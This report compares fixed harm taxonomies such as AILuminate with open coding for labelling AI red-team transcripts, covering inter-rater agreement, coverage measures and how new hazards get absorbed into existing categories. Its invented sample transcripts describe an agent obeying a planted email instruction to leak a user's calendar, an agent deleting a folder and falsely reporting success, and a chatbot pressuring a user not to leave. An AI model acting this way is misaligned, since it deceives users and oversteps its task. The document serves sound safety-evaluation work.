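# Coding red-team data: existing harm taxonomies compared with open coding

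## What it means to code red-team transcripts

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults. The testers may work for the company that built the system or for a contractor, or they may be members of the public who have entered a competition. One tester might try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making a poison. Another might hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as sending email or running programs) follows it. Each attempt leaves a transcript of the tester's messages, the system's replies and any actions the system took.

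Coding red-team transcripts means sorting them into categories, as social scientists have long done with interviews. There are too many transcripts for anyone to keep in their head. The corpus Anthropic released in 2022 contains tens of thousands of attempts, and *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the results site of Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, gives a total of 8.5 million conversations. Someone who wants to know whether a new model leaks more personal data than the old one needs a number for each model, which requires deciding which transcripts count as leaks. Engineers who work on self-harm replies need the transcripts on that topic separated from the rest.

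### Codes and codebooks

A code is a label that a reader gives to a piece of data. A codebook lists and defines the codes and gives rules for using them, including in ambiguous cases.

In deductive coding, the researcher fixes the categories before reading the data, usually by borrowing a harm taxonomy, a published and organised list of the harms or hazards of AI systems. The coder then reads each transcript and decides which category it belongs to. Open coding, also known as inductive coding, starts without a list. The coder writes a short description of what went wrong in each transcript, such as "gives a stranger a tenant's address". After a few hundred transcripts, the coder groups and renames the descriptions until they settle into categories. Hybrid coding starts from a predefined list, and the coder adds or changes categories when the data do not fit.

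A fixed list often ends with a residual category, "Other", for data that fit nowhere else. The usefulness of this category depends almost entirely on whether someone later reads the data placed in it.

### Three things to label in one transcript

In an invented example, a tester tells a chatbot that he is writing a novel about a hospital pharmacist who steals opioids, and asks how she would falsify the stock records to get past an audit. The chatbot says it cannot help with fraud, then writes a scene in which the pharmacist explains a workable trick to a colleague.

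Coders can record three separate facts about a red-team transcript: the harm sought, such as theft, drug crime or fraud; the attack strategy, meaning how the tester tried to cause the failure, such as a fictional frame; and what the system did, such as stating a refusal but still providing what was asked. A tally of one is a poor guide to the others. If coders record only the harm sought, the totals mostly describe what testers chose or were instructed to try. A system that refused every request would produce the same totals as one that granted them all.

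Published codebooks differ in which of these they cover. AILuminate is a safety benchmark, a standard set of test prompts with a scoring method, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons. Its developers' paper, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), tells annotators to judge the response and to use the prompt only for context and signs of intent. Under this guidance, the pharmacist transcript is a borderline case. Characters in a story may say things that the system may not say to a user directly, which would permit what the pharmacist says. But the system must not enable crime with knowledge that goes beyond what is common, and one way to go beyond it is to turn available information into a plan of action, which would rule out what she says. Two careful coders could disagree on this transcript, and the guidance has them flag such cases for further review.

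Each AILuminate prompt belongs to one hazard category, but the response may break the rules of another category, or of several. The human annotators only have to decide whether the response is unacceptable under any of them. If a prompt about fraud draws out somebody's bank details, the annotator marks a violation and does not have to record that it was a privacy violation. This is sensible for a pass-or-fail benchmark, but it leaves out the information a team needs to learn what kinds of failure its testers found.

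Attack strategies have their own taxonomies. MLCommons (2026) published one for single-turn jailbreaks, which are single prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. It groups attacks by how they manipulate the model, regardless of the outcome, and puts each attack in exactly one category at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Keeping strategy separate from harm lets researchers compare a model's safety with and without an attack, which they couldn't do with a single set of labels that treated "jailbreak" and "privacy" as rival categories. In its draft jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons applies various attack techniques under the same grading rules as the ordinary safety test, so that the drop in safety can be attributed to the attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under standard use, and that every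 model tested did worse under attack.

Much of the field uses the word "harm" loosely when it refers to "harm categories". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) follows an international engineering standard in which a harm is damage or loss to people and a hazard is a source or situation that could cause it. By that standard, a red-team transcript nearly always contains a hazard but no harm. For example, a tester who extracts a recipe for nerve gas has not poisoned anyone. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

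### A list of 21 risks from the literature

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and social groups |
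| Information hazards | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from poor information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
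| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on a system that seems human; exploiting users' trust; stereotypes conveyed by the system's implied gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to the benefits |

They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They drew on other people's research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and the social sciences, and on reports from civil society groups and the press, then added risks from their own experience. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They left out risks that depend on a specific application, on images or robotics, or on capabilities several years away, and they called the result a snapshot that would need updating.

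The taxonomy was meant to structure a debate, and parts of it would be hard to apply to transcripts. The four risks in the last row could hardly turn up in a transcript, since a chat log doesn't include, for example, a data centre's emissions. Worse performance for some groups would show only across many transcripts. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that collected AI risks from published documents, started from a later version of this taxonomy because it was highly cited, covered areas common to other lists and had been through several updates. The review team had to operationalise the scheme before they could code with it, and did so partly by comparing each risk's description with the wording in the original. Transcripts are messier than the risks they coded, which researchers had already written up in prose.

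### Twelve hazard categories made for testing

According to Vidgen and colleagues, MLCommons built the first version of the AILuminate categories over ten weeks in a small writing group, with comments from a larger working group at weekly meetings. The writers interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets, a similar number of research and policy papers, and the community guidelines of ten or more industry trust and safety teams. They then refined the definitions by writing prompts and seeing where the definitions caused problems. They prioritised a hazard if the activity is widely recognised as illegal across countries, or if it poses heightened risks to society or to individuals.

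That gave 13 categories. Version 1.0 has 12, because electoral matters became part of specialised advice. Ghosh and colleagues arrange these 12 in three groups.

| Group | Meaning | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Can lead to bodily harm to the user or others | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Unlikely to cause bodily harm, but may lead to crime or other harm to individuals or society | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
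| Contextual | Harmful in some settings and harmless in others | Specialised advice (electoral, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

Each category is defined much like a codebook entry. For example, a response may describe violent crime but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Vidgen and colleagues wanted the categories to be mutually exclusive, so they wrote rules for overlaps. Violence against oneself goes under suicide and self-harm. A sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes even when it involves physical violence, unless the victim is under 18, in which case it goes under child sexual exploitation. For later versions, they were also considering a tagging system that would let one test item have several categories.

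MLCommons had suppliers write prompts to fit this list, a thousand per category in each of two sets of 12,000. Every prompt had a category before any model replied to it, and the equal numbers make failure rates easy to compare. In red teaming, the testers choose what to try, and the coder has to find a category afterwards. The list has no residual category. The benchmark doesn't need one because its prompts were written to fit, but a red team that borrows the list will probably need to add one.

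The benchmark has grown since then, but its categories seem not to have changed. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that this version still has twelve hazard categories and that it covers only single exchanges, which excludes hazards such as bias that need a longer context. In mid-2026 MLCommons still described the safety benchmark as v1.0 with twelve categories, and its draft jailbreak benchmark reuses the same taxonomy. A separate group is working on a standard for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Other lists keep appearing. In December 2026 NVIDIA launched risk-testing tools that include a new Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, developed with Microsoft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open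 Models* (2026).

### Whether two coders agree

A category is of little use for counting if two people apply it differently. Researchers therefore often have two coders label the same transcripts and measure inter-rater agreement, how far their labels match. The raw percentage flatters them, because some matches would happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

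Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts and mark each one as "privacy" or "not privacy". Each marks 20 as privacy. They agree on 10 of these, and both mark the same 70 as not privacy, so observed agreement is 80 in 100, or 0.80. If they had each labeled transcripts at random, choosing "privacy" 20% of the time, both would choose "privacy" 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and "not privacy" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

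A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder had marked half the transcripts as privacy, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on how common a category is as well as on how carefully people code. This matters for red-team data because some of the most serious hazards are rare.

Kappa also favours deductive coding. Two coders with the same codebook can calculate kappa after their first round of coding. Two open coders who have each invented their own labels must first agree on a common list and recode the data with it, and by then they are coding deductively. A high kappa does not show that the categories are good. If the codebook has no entry for a new hazard and its rules assign every instance to "nonviolent crimes", the coders may agree perfectly while the results do not show it as a separate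 hazard, a problem called absorption in this report.

### Counting and discovery

Comparing this month's model with last month's, or one company's system with another's, requires stable categories, which is a strong reason to use a published list. But a team also needs to be able to add categories if it wants to know whether testers have found something nobody had thought to list. Open coding allows this at every transcript, though it is slow and its results are hard to compare with anyone else's. A red team usually wants both comparison and discovery, so it needs to know which method serves which purpose, how much it loses by choosing only one, and whether a hybrid recovers most of the loss.

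A direct test would have separate coders apply each method to the same red-team corpus, then compare their findings. No such study seems to have been published. The existing evidence is mostly indirect and comes from arguments about method, surveys of what red teams do, experiments on related tasks, and projects that used one method or a mixture.

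## The two procedures applied to the same transcripts

AI testers borrowed both procedures from the social sciences, and the instructions followed here come mostly from researchers who study hospitals and end-of-life care. *The qualitative content analysis process* (2008) describes much the same preparation for both procedures. For red-team data, the team must decide what counts as one item and what the coders will label. In the example below, an item is a whole transcript and the coders label what the system did.

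### Deductive coding, step by step

Hsieh and Shannon (2005), in *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis*, describe a version of deductive coding that they call directed content analysis. In their hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know how well Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief describe what dying patients feel. The researcher turns the stages (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) into codes, writes a working definition of each, and applies the codes to interviews with patients. A red team codes its transcripts the same way, with a harm taxonomy in place of the five stages.

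1. Choose the scheme. The team picks a published list that suits its data and adds a residual category if the list has none.
2. Write decision rules. Published definitions rarely settle every case. Kübler-Ross's terms are vague, so Hsieh and Shannon suggest that an outside auditor examine the researcher's definitions before the study starts.
3. Train the coders. They code some practice transcripts separately, compare results, and change the rules where they disagreed for a good reason.
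4. Code the transcripts. The coders can assign categories from the first page, or they can first highlight every passage that looks relevant and assign categories afterwards. Highlighting first is slower but safer when the aim is to catch every instance, because someone reading with a list in hand may skip over whatever is not on it.
5. Measure agreement, usually with kappa, on transcripts that two people have coded independently.
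6. Deal with the leftovers. In Hsieh and Shannon's procedure, the researcher gives them a new code, or sets them aside and decides later whether they form a new category or a subcategory of an old one.

The last step makes directed content analysis a hybrid of deductive and inductive coding. A strictly deductive coder would put the leftover data under "Other" and stop there.

### Six transcripts coded with a fixed list

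The following six transcripts, and both codings of them, are the author's own invention.

1. A tester asks for a joke about immigrants from a certain country. The chatbot calls them all lazy and stupid.
2. A tester asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. The chatbot gives a figure and says it is safe for everyone.
3. A tester tells a companion chatbot, a product sold as a friend or partner, that he is leaving. It replies that it will be hurt if he goes.
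4. A tester asks an agent to archive a folder. The agent deletes the folder and reports that the archive is complete.
5. A tester asks for a five-star review of a kettle he has never owned. The chatbot writes one that describes two years of daily use.
6. A tester asks an agent to sort an inbox, where he has planted an email containing a hidden instruction. The agent obeys the instruction, forwards the user's private calendar to an outside address, and reports only that the inbox is sorted.

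The deductive coding uses the twelve AILuminate categories plus "Other".

| Transcript | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult | Hate | Demeans people because of their origin |
| 2. Painkiller | Specialised advice | Health advice without a disclaimer |
| 3. Companion | Other | Fits no definition |
| 4. Deleted folder | Other | Fits no definition |
| 5. Kettle review | Nonviolent crimes | Added rule: deceiving buyers counts as fraud |
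| 6. Calendar | Privacy | Added rules: actions count as well as text, and a calendar counts as sensitive information |

The insult is the easiest of the six to code, though the category is narrower than its name suggests. The definition by Ghosh and colleagues covers people demeaned for "sensitive personal characteristics" but explicitly excludes profession, so the same joke about estate agents would be acceptable.

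Coding the painkiller transcript takes no medical training, because AILuminate's annotators check whether the response contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, and ignore accuracy. A correct dose with no disclaimer is therefore a violation, while a dangerous dose with a disclaimer is not. A red team that worries about poisoning would probably want a different rule, but its figures for specialised advice would then not be comparable with AILuminate's.

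The companion chatbot transcript fits "nonviolent crimes" most closely, because that definition includes psychological abuse. But the response has to enable, encourage or endorse a crime, and one plea to stay hardly does that. A coder without an "Other" option might well file the transcript there anyway, which would be a case of absorption.

The deleted folder also fits no category. The list of nonviolent crimes includes vandalism, and the agent did destroy something, but it did not help anyone commit a crime. The false report has no category either. Defamation requires a false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation, and the agent's false statement was about its own work.

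Whether the kettle review counts as fraud may depend on the country. The coder here counts text written to deceive buyers as fraud. Another team could reasonably decide not to, and the two teams' totals for nonviolent crimes would then differ even if neither had made a mistake.

The coder needs two rules for the calendar. The first is that a calendar counts as private information. AILuminate's examples are things like home addresses, login details and bank-account numbers, but a calendar can show when a house will be empty, so it seems fair to include it. The second is that actions count as well as words. This addresses a more serious problem, because the definitions apply to the text of a chatbot's response, and here the agent wrote that the inbox is sorted. There is nothing wrong in those words alone. The second rule doesn't help with the deleted folder, because there is still no category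 for what the agent did.

### Open coding, step by step

Hsieh and Shannon call open coding "conventional content analysis". In their hypothetical example, a researcher studies the emotional reactions of hospice patients without a theory to start from. She reads each interview from beginning to end, then rereads it, highlighting passages that seem to describe an emotion and writing a few words beside each, using the patient's own words where she can. After three or four interviews, she decides on provisional codes. She applies them to the remaining interviews, adds a code whenever something doesn't fit, and recodes the early interviews to match.

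Once everything has a code, the researcher reads all the passages under each one. She combines codes that turn out to be the same and splits those that cover two things. She arranges the results in a hierarchy if they fit one, writes definitions and picks examples. Hsieh and Shannon recommend ending with 10 to 15 groups. She compares her categories with Kübler-Ross's only when she writes the discussion, and a red team working this way would likewise wait until the end to consult the published taxonomies.

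Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, put open coding inside a longer procedure. Grounded theory is a way of building an explanation out of data, and it has three kinds of coding:

- In open coding, the researcher compares incidents and gives similar ones the same label. A patient says that he spreads his activities over the morning and rests between shaving and bathing, and the researcher labels this "pacing". Later she groups "pacing" with "resting" and "watching one's diet" as strategies for controlling an illness.
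- In axial coding, she works out how each category relates to its subcategories. She asks under what conditions the thing happens, in what context, what people do, and what follows, and she checks her answers against more data.
- In selective coding, she ties all the categories to one core category that expresses what the study is mainly about, and fills in any categories that are still thin.

She writes memos throughout to track ideas and open questions. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* describes how Barney Glaser, Strauss's former collaborator, rejected this version of the method in a 1992 book subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*.

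Corbin and Strauss also insist that analysis begin with the first piece of data, so that it can guide what the researcher collects next. A red team could do this by coding each day's transcripts and telling the testers what to look for the next day. If a team receives a finished corpus, its analysis can't guide collection, so its work is closer to conventional content analysis than to grounded theory, even if it uses grounded theory's vocabulary.

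### The same six transcripts without a list

| Transcript | First labels | Categories after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult | Calls a whole group lazy and stupid | Demeaning a group |
| 2. Painkiller | Says a dose is safe for everyone; asks nothing about the person | False reassurance |
| 3. Companion | Says it will be hurt; makes leaving feel unkind | Emotional pressure |
| 4. Deleted folder | Deletes instead of archiving; reports a success that didn't happen | Unrequested action; false reassurance |
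| 5. Kettle review | Invents a customer's experience | Faked testimony |
| 6. Calendar | Obeys a stranger's email; sends private data out; leaves this out of its report | Unrequested action; false reassurance |

The code "false reassurance" came from comparing the painkiller transcript with the deleted-folder transcript. One involves medical advice and the other a file operation, but in both the user ends up believing that something is safe or finished because the system said so without good grounds. The definition then had to be widened from false statements to include misleading omissions so that it covered the calendar transcript, where "the inbox is sorted" leaves the user thinking that nothing else happened. The coder would need to reread the earlier transcripts using the wider definition.

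The coder first grouped the insult and the kettle review under something like "harmful writing on request", but separated them after comparing them again, because an insult degrades the people it is about and a fake review misleads the people who read it. The kettle review and the companion chatbot's claim both describe an experience that the coder has good reason to doubt. The coder kept them apart because the chatbot's claim puts pressure on the user and the review deceives strangers, but could have grouped them instead. The decision belongs in a memo, in case later transcripts make "invented experience" look like the better category.

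Axial coding would help most with "unrequested action". In transcript 4 the agent got its user's instruction wrong, and in transcript 6 it followed an instruction from someone else. Both end with the user's data wrongly changed or disclosed, but the engineers would need to fix a different problem in each. The category therefore needs two subcategories, and the team would want to know whether each appears under other conditions, such as when the agent has to ask permission before it acts.

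Selective coding is harder to justify here. One candidate for the core category is that users cannot tell from the reply what information the system has or what it has done. That covers transcripts 2, 4 and 6, but not the insult. Corbin and Strauss admit that even experienced researchers sometimes struggle to choose a core category. A red team that wants a codebook and doesn't need a theory can reasonably stop before this stage.

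Red teams should also be cautious about the open-coding rule that a concept stays provisional until it turns up repeatedly or is absent where one would expect it. "Emotional pressure" appears once in six transcripts, so it is still provisional. The rule makes sense for a theory of how nurses work, but in a safety test one transcript may be enough reason to investigate.

### Comparing the results

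The deductive coding gives one case each of hate, specialised advice, nonviolent crimes and privacy, and two cases of "Other". Another team that used AILuminate's categories could compare its counts with these. It would first have to check the added rules, since a privacy count that includes agents' actions will be higher than one that doesn't. It would also have to check what the testers were trying to do, since failure rates from teams that attacked different things would not be comparable even if their categories matched.

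In the open coding, "false reassurance" is the most common category, with three transcripts. The deductive table doesn't show this pattern because the same three transcripts are split among specialised advice, privacy and "Other". A developer could act on the pattern directly, for instance by having agents check that a task is complete before they say it is. But no other team has a count of false reassurance to compare with this one.

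Absorption can also happen in open coding, when the coder groups the first labels. One of the first labels for the calendar was "sends private data out", and it disappeared when the coder grouped the labels into the five final categories. Those categories don't show how many transcripts exposed personal information. Keeping the first labels in the data file takes little effort and lets the coder regroup them without reading the transcripts again.

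In one psychology study, a well-known published taxonomy of goals fit real data poorly. *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 3,000 personal goals from participants in Colombia. The taxonomy had no category for education, which came up repeatedly in the data, and its hedonism category centred on sexual pleasure, which no participant had mentioned as a goal. The researchers built their own categories instead. Most of the AILuminate categories are also empty in the six-transcript example, but six transcripts are too few to tell us much about the list.

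### Time and skill

Open coding by hand is slow. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024), the most careful comparison of open coders, used 127 chat messages and two interviews of about two hours each, and its human coders still needed tens of hours. Carmona-Díaz and colleagues say manual analysis is practical for dozens to hundreds of items, and that developing the categories takes weeks or months. Red-team corpora can be a hundred times larger than that.

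Open coding also produces many labels. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), a dataset of 1,000 quotations had 680 different open codes. Somebody has to group these codes before the results are useful. According to guidelines cited in the paper, open coding requires no prior knowledge of the topic, but this grouping step, called axial coding, depends heavily on it. A newcomer could label transcript 6 "obeys a stranger's email", but would need to know how attackers plant instructions to group it with a web page that hijacks a shopping agent.

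A team can save time by openly coding a random sample, but the sample may miss rare hazards. If a hazard appears in 1 of every 2,000 transcripts, the chance that a sample of 500 contains no examples of it is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78 per cent. A deductive coder who reads the whole corpus would see every example, though she might put them in the wrong category. The team could also have a language model suggest categories for the whole corpus. Carmona-Díaz and colleagues estimate that this takes days and can handle thousands to millions of items, with people still evaluating and correcting the categories.

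Deductive coding requires different skills from inductive coding. In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude from the methods literature that inductive coders often need experience or an expert to guide them. Deductive coders need less practice at finding hidden patterns, but they have to understand every category and its implications more thoroughly. They spend much of their time in meetings about exceptions. The AILuminate coding took six assignments and three added rules, and a larger corpus would produce many more arguments like the one about the kettle review before the rules stabilised.

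### Checking a fixed codebook

When two coders share a fixed codebook and kappa is low for one category, the team usually revisits that category's definition. In the example, kappa would probably be low for "nonviolent crimes", since one coder might include the kettle review and another might not.

Ordinary kappa assumes one label per transcript. When coders can give several, the team needs a way to count partial matches. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which sets out an audit for codebooks made by language models, uses a measure called MASI distance:

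MASI distance = 1 − (shared labels / all distinct labels) × overlap weight

The weight is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they only partly overlap, and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose one coder gives the calendar transcript "privacy" and another gives it "privacy" and "nonviolent crimes". They share one label out of two, and one set contains the other, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The measure penalizes an extra label harshly, even when the coders agree about the main problem.

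The team also needs to check that the list fits the data, and coverage figures can mislead here. *Who Writes the Codebook?* measures coverage as the share of items that received at least one code, including the residual code, "Other". By that measure, the deductive coding of the six transcripts has 100 per cent coverage, but this falls to 67 per cent when "Other" is left out. The lower figure is more useful for this check, although it too would miss absorption.

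### Checking open codes

Two people can give the same transcript different open codes and both be right. One coder might label the companion transcript "claims to have feelings" and another "makes leaving feel unkind", which would lower their agreement score. Coders also differ in how finely they divide the data. In *Optimizing Generative AI's Accuracy and Transparency in Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), two researchers produced 69 and 102 codes from the same data. A third reviewer found 67 codes that both had in some form, and reported a merged set of 106 (the figures given imply 104). The longer list included nearly all of the shorter one, and about a third of its codes had no counterpart there.

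Chen and colleagues therefore compare each coder with the combined codes of the whole team, so that no single person's codes serve as the correct answer. Their software builds the merged set as follows:

1. It turns each code's label and definition into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then measures the distance between every pair of codes, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.
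2. It merges codes that are closer than 0.4 and keeps apart those that are further than 0.6. Between those limits, merging gets harder if the codes came from different passages or if the result would be too broad. Without this brake, "user feedback" would swallow both "soliciting feedback" and "integrating feedback".
3. A language model writes a label and definition for each merged code, and the process repeats until nothing more merges. Codes that stay separate but are still within 0.6 of each other count as neighbours.

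Each coder then gets a value for each code in the merged set. The value is 1 if the coder had that code. Otherwise it is the share of the code's neighbours that the coder had, so someone who found two of its four neighbours gets 0.5. A code's weight is the sum of all the coders' values for it, which makes widely noticed codes count for more. The main measure is coverage:

coverage = sum of (value × weight) / sum of weights

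The formula printed in the paper leaves the weight out of the numerator. With that formula, the coders' coverages would have to add up to 100 per cent, but the reported coverages add up to far more, so the team probably included the weight in its calculation.

Suppose that three people openly code the six transcripts, their merged set has four codes, and none of the codes are neighbours.

| Merged code | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Weight |
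|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| False reassurance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unrequested action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Emotional pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | |

Coder B has the highest coverage, with 7 of the 8 points of weight. But only coder C noticed the companion chatbot, which may be the most interesting find in the set. It adds little to coder C's coverage, because a code that only one person found has a low weight. Chen and colleagues measure such codes separately with novelty, which is the share of these one-person codes that a coder contributed. Coder C's novelty here is 100 per cent and the others' is zero. They also measure density, which is how many codes a coder used to reach their coverage, and divergence, which is how far the coder's distribution of codes differs from the team's.

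Novelty is the most relevant of the four measures for red teams, but it is also the least stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same codes, novelty varied by 8 to 65 per cent of its average, compared with 1.5 to 5.5 per cent for divergence. They recommend using novelty only to find codes that a person should look at. That is still useful, because an odd code could be a mistake or a discovery, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

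They tried the method on four human coders for the chat messages, three for the interviews, and five ways of coding with a language model. Almost every coder, human or machine, missed at least one whole cluster of related codes. In the interviews, the three people together missed a cluster about working cultures and how people seek help. Prompts that made the model code one message at a time did much better than prompts that gave it long stretches of text. On the chat messages, the best of the five methods reached 79.1 per cent coverage with 282 codes, while the four people combined reached 75.5 per cent with 340.

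Chen and colleagues say they are not claiming that machines outperformed people, with good reason. All five methods ran on the same model, so their agreement added weight to their codes without being independent evidence. The comparison also doesn't test whether another reader could find a given code in the data, so some of what the people "missed" may not have been there. And if every coder overlooks a hazard, it is missing from the merged set and no one's measured coverage falls. The finding that individual coders leave large gaps is more secure, and it is a good reason to have several people openly code the same transcripts.

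*Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) compares a model's codes with a human reference set. It measures how many of the human codes the model recovered and how many of the model's codes match a human one, but notes that an unmatched code may still be valid. *LOGOS* (2025) tests a finished codebook on data that wasn't used to make it. A language model codes the new items without inventing any codes, and the researchers measure how many of the codes it uses and how well they capture each item. A red team could easily do the same by holding back a fifth of its transcripts. If a large share of those transcripts need a code that doesn't exist yet, the codebook isn't finished.

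Once the codebook is finished, the team can apply it deductively to the rest of the corpus, and agreement scores become meaningful again. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of software configuration files written by language models, followed this order. It built up codes for the models' errors from a small starting list, returned to earlier files whenever the codes changed, and had a second coder apply the final codebook to part of the sample. Its reported kappa measures agreement on whether each file was usable, so it doesn't show how well the two coders agreed on the kinds of error. A red team should calculate kappa for the hazard categories themselves, because coders can agree that a response is bad without agreeing on what is wrong with it.

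## How a fixed taxonomy can hide a new hazard

Suppose a red team tests companion chatbots and finds that some of them plead with users who try to leave, as in the third of the six invented transcripts. AILuminate's list, which the team is using as its codebook, has no category for this. The hazard is therefore new to the codebook, though it may not be new to the field, since another published taxonomy could well cover it. The coders still have to put the transcripts somewhere, and if they choose an existing category, the result is absorption.

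### Where the hazard gets lost

The coder can miss the new hazard on first reading, since "nonviolent crimes" roughly fits a plea to stay. A coder with 300 transcripts to finish by Friday will probably use that label because it is quicker than "Other", which tends to invite questions from whoever runs the project. The next section describes a real case in which a fake-news reply was flagged as violence.

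A rule of one label per transcript can hide a new hazard even when the coder notices everything. Say the chatbot pleads with a user to stay and also gives him his ex-wife's home address. Privacy is the obvious label, and the right one if the coder can choose only one, but the data then contains no record of the plea.

If the coder does use "Other", the hazard may go unread, since that category is usually small and nobody is responsible for fixing the problems in it. Finally, a team can code everything well but publish only top-level totals. A report that gave only totals for AILuminate's three groups would count pleading chatbots in the same total as defamation and software piracy.

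Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. A neglected "Other" category or an over-summarised report takes an afternoon to fix, because the labels are still in the data file. If the coder never recorded the unusual feature, someone has to know which transcripts to go back to and reread them.

### A simple model

Of N transcripts, let a share h show a hazard that has no category. Coders send a fraction r of these to "Other" and the rest to an existing category k, which truly holds a share p of the transcripts. The totals are then:

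category k shows N(p + h(1 − r))

"Other" gains Nhr

Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts, of which 120 involve nonviolent crimes and 30 involve emotional pressure, which its taxonomy has no category for. Coders put 6 of the 30 under "Other" and the remaining 24 under "Nonviolent crimes", which then shows 144 transcripts instead of 120. The team would probably conclude that its chatbot is too willing to help with fraud and would work on refusals, which do nothing for the 24 miscoded transcripts.

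Trends can mislead more than single totals. Suppose the work on refusals succeeds while the pleading gets worse:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| True nonviolent crimes | 120 | 100 |
| Emotional pressure filed under nonviolent crimes | 24 | 44 |
| Emotional pressure filed under "Other" | 6 | 11 |
| Nonviolent crimes as reported | 144 | 144 |

The reported figure stays the same even though the team has reduced one problem by a sixth and another has nearly doubled. The only sign of either change is five more transcripts in "Other".

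Rereading a few transcripts from each category takes little time and helps catch misfiled cases. In the first month, a sixth of the transcripts in nonviolent crimes don't belong there, so ten random ones will include at least one misfiled case with probability 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 0.84. This is optimistic because the reader also has to recognise the case. If she is using the same codebook and spots a misfiled transcript only half the time, the probability of finding one falls to 0.58.

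The chance of finding a misfiled transcript falls much further for rare hazards. Suppose there are 10,000 transcripts with the same p and r, but only 3 in every 1,000 show emotional pressure. The Nonviolent crimes category then contains 1,224 transcripts, of which 24 are misfiled, and a random sample of ten will include at least one of the 24 about 18 per cent of the time. To get back to 84 per cent, the team would have to reread about 90 transcripts.

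The conclusion depends heavily on r, and there seems to be no published estimate of it for red-team transcripts. If r were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the count for nonviolent crimes would be 126, "Other" would gain 24, and reading "Other" would be enough to find the problem. Experiments on omitted answer options, discussed in a later section, give some idea of what people do when the right answer isn't on the list. In the model, every misfiled transcript also goes to a single category. If coders scattered them over all twelve, each would gain about two, and probably nobody would notice.

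### Why high agreement is no warning

Suppose two coders label the first month's transcripts independently, and both put the same 24 cases of emotional pressure under nonviolent crimes and the same 6 under "Other". If they also agree on the rest, kappa is 1.

If one of them is replaced by a coder who sees that a plea isn't a crime and puts all 30 under "Other", the two agree on whether a transcript is a nonviolent crime in 976 of 1,000 cases. Chance agreement is 0.771, so kappa falls from 1 to (0.976 − 0.771) / (1 − 0.771), or about 0.90, even though the new coder is better. The two would then normally meet to discuss their disagreements. If they decide that pleading counts as psychological abuse, kappa returns to 1 and the labels hide the hazard again.

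Because the hazard is rare, kappa would stay high even if coders handled it inconsistently. If each coder independently labeled a case of emotional pressure "Other" with probability 0.2, they would disagree on about ten of the thousand transcripts, and kappa would be about 0.96. A team that looks only at kappa would miss those ten transcripts, which are worth reading.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures such as kappa, already distinguishes reliability, which is whether coders label consistently, from validity, which is whether the labels capture the truth about the data. Validity requires reliability, but reliable labels can still be invalid, since two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". In lecture slides, Artstein (2012) gives the example of a mercury thermometer,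 which gives consistent readings even if nobody has calibrated it properly. He also warns that agreement results don't carry over from one domain to another, so a team that measured kappa on chatbot transcripts would need to measure it again when it starts testing agents.

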